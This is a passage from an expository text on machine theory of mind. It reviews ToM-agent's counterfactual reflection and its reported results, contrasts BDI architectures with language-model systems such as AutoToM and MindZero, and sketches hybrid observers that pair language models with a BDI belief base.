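Unlike AutoToM and thought tracing, which interpret a finished story, ToM-agent has to decide what to say next in a conversation. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) set up dialogues between two language-model agents. One receives beliefs, desires and intentions in ordinary language and speaks accordingly. The other keeps three guesses about what these are, each with a level of confidence, and bases its replies on the guess it is most confident in.

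The agent revises its guesses through what Yang and colleagues call counterfactual reflection. Suppose the agent is asking someone to donate to a charity and thinks he is reluctant because he is short of money. It predicts that he will say he can't afford it, but he asks how much of the money goes on salaries. The agent scores how similar the prediction and the real reply are, from 0 to 1. It then imagines what he would have said if its guess were wrong, for instance if he distrusted charities, and scores that reply too. It uses the comparison to adjust its guesses and its confidence in them.

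Scoring a guess about another person's mental state by how well it predicts what they do resembles using the likelihood in Bayes' rule. But the score compares only sentences, and people with different motives can say similar things. For example, a poor man and a distrustful one might both say "Not today, thanks."

Yang and colleagues had three people judge how well the guesses matched the real beliefs, desires and intentions. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a system's guesses that are right with the share of the right answers it finds (recall). With GPT-4, counterfactual reflection raised the F1 score for beliefs from 0.36 to 0.46 in conversations about emotional support and from 0.40 to 0.47 in those about donating. For intentions, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 in the emotional support conversations and rose from 0.29 to 0.32 in the donation ones.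 The paper's tables appear to swap the columns for F1 and recall, so the figures given here are the ones that fit the definition of F1. The scores are low, and the standard for a match is unclear because the paper puts the cut-off at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The other agent was also supposed to judge whether it had been understood, which requires second-order theory of mind. Here the F1 score for intentions rose from 0.27 to 0.54 in the emotional conversations, but none of the three scores changed by more than 0.01 in the conversations about donating.

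The agent succeeded in more conversations than an agent without theory of mind. With GPT-4, the success rate within ten turns rose from 43% to 55% for emotional support and from 45% to 55% for persuasion. With GPT-3.5, it rose from 41% to 53% for emotional support and from 38% to 44% for persuasion. If each figure comes from 100 conversations, as the set-up suggests, any one of these gains could be due to chance, but the rate rose in all four comparisons.

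However, a conversation counted as a success if the other agent decided that its beliefs, desires and intentions had been understood. The persuader could succeed with the man who distrusts charities even if he gave no money. Both speakers were language models, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have felt understood.

### BDI in name and in architecture

None of these systems has a BDI architecture. ToM-agent uses the most similar vocabulary, but its "intentions" are sentences in a prompt. It has no interpreter to select a plan based on them, keep to it as conditions change, or drop it when it becomes impossible, as a BDI agent has. The systems also differ in how they use their inferences.

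| System | Source of likelihoods | BDI | Use of the inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-truck model | A planner | No, though it represents beliefs and desires | Inferring minds and facts about the world |
| I-POMDPs and PsychSim | A planner, with nested models | No | Updating beliefs and choosing actions |
| AutoToM | A language model | No, though it represents beliefs and goals | Answering questions, and later choosing actions |
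| Thought tracing | A language model | No | Keeping a record of someone's thoughts, to answer questions |
| ToM-agent | The similarity of predicted and real replies | Vocabulary only | Updating its guesses and choosing what to say |

The conference version of *AutoToM* (Zhang, 2025), the source for the entry on AutoToM's actions, reports that the method can also guide an agent's decisions in a simulated or physical setting. It also reports that AutoToM's confidence resembles people's, which partly addresses the concern that the method rewards certainty for its own sake.

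An agent that helps someone in real time cannot wait for dozens of calls to a language model. *MindZero* (2026) describes a way to do most of the computation during training. A language model proposes mental states, and a planner calculates how likely the observed actions would be if the person had them. The model receives a reward for proposals that make the actions likely, so nobody has to label what people were thinking. After training, it produces such proposals quickly by itself. Rewarding likelihood alone would risk favoring implausible explanations that fit the actions well, whereas Bayes' rule also weighs how probable each explanation was beforehand. For example, "Ann wants to carry an umbrella whatever the weather" predicts that Ann will carry an umbrella better than "Ann believes it is raining" does, even though it is less plausible.

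### What is gained and lost without rules

AutoToM needed no rules about florists, roses or monkeys to interpret Kavya's story. A TomAbd agent would need rules about all three, so a programmer would have to anticipate them. Language models also accept ordinary prose, so a program can interpret a conversation without anyone first translating it into logic.

The substitutes for the rules are less dependable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, omits relevant mental variables, and estimates likelihoods inaccurately when several hypotheses are similar. Similar hypotheses also cause problems for thought tracing. If three of its four hypotheses are different wordings of "she thinks it is raining", that idea starts with three-quarters of the weight. The prior then depends on how the language model happened to phrase its ideas, much as an "or"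 made counting answer sets favour the book over the film.

The language model's estimates may also be inconsistent with each other. It might give a probability of 0.9 that Ann takes the umbrella and, when prompted separately, 0.3 that she leaves it, though the two should sum to 1. Bayes' rule produces a plausible-looking posterior from either number, so the contradiction doesn't show in the result.

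Explanations also become harder to check. Zhang and colleagues argue that AutoToM is interpretable because people can inspect the variables it used and how they are connected, which is an advantage over a bare answer from a language model. Someone who doubts the conclusion about Kavya can see that it rests on how unlikely she would be to use damaged roses. But if that estimate looks wrong, they have nothing further to inspect. With a BDI agent, they can look up the plan rule and check whether the actor follows it.

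### Combining BDI agents with learned components

Some researchers want to keep the BDI architecture and use machine learning inside it. Agiollo and Omicini use the term "eliminativism", borrowed from Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, for the view that beliefs, goals and intentions become unnecessary once a learned model performs well. They accept that dropping these concepts may do no harm in a simple system with a few agents, but argue that developers of larger systems need them to design the software properly and understand what it does. Ricci and colleagues propose "generative BDI" agents, in which generative models help manage beliefs, goals and intentions at key steps of the reasoning cycle.

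Language-model agents arguably already keep something like beliefs, in the form of written notes. Agiollo and Omicini agree that these notes correspond to a belief base and that a language model could convert one into the other. The conversion matters because an interpreter can check formal beliefs for contradictions, whereas contradictory notes may not cause an error until the agent acts on them.

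To work on the conversion, Zuppiroli and colleagues have written an ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing beliefs, desires, intentions and the links between them. In one line of experiments, they give it to a language model to test whether it helps the model detect inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. In another, they connect it to SEMAS, a platform for running BDI agents, which translates statements in a standard web format into an agent's beliefs and back. The ontology is meant to let people look up details such as which process produced a belief, what justifies it and when it held. If Ben's agent recorded its conclusions about Ann in this form, someone could look up why it thinks she expects rain and see that the reason is the umbrella.

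A hybrid observer could use a language model to suggest explanations that nobody wrote rules for, and a BDI agent's belief base to rule out those that sound plausible but are impossible. To explain why Ann took the umbrella, the language model might suggest that she saw the rain (probability 0.6), heard a forecast (0.3), or is returning it to a friend (0.1). The belief base records that she has spent the whole morning in a room without windows, and it includes an integrity constraint that nobody can see rain from such a room. The agent therefore removes the first explanation and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25.

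The constraint removes only explanations that contradict something the agent knows. If Ann took the umbrella as a prop for the office play, and the language model didn't suggest that explanation, the agent will conclude that she took it because of the forecast, and nothing will indicate the error. The language model can also mistranslate its suggestions into logic, and a mistranslated explanation may pass a check that a correct translation would have failed.

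The agent must also decide what to store. An ordinary belief base holds statements without probabilities, so the simplest policy is to add any conclusion whose probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. But if ten independent conclusions each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%, and a plan that depends on all of them will usually fail. Storing the probabilities, as Belkaid and Sabouret's virtual recruiter did, avoids this, but someone must then choose percentages for the conditions in plan rules, such as "if it is at least 80% certain that Ann expects rain".

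The tests of AutoToM and thought tracing did not include a BDI agent, so they cannot show what a hybrid would gain or lose. A fair comparison would need a setting where both approaches could work, such as Hanabi with an unfamiliar partner. A language model could suggest conventions the partner might be using, the partner's earlier hints would change the probability of each, and TomAbd could work out what "red" means under each. If Cathy gave "play this" a probability of 0.6 and "keep this" 0.4, TomAbd's cautious policy would already stop her from playing the red 5.
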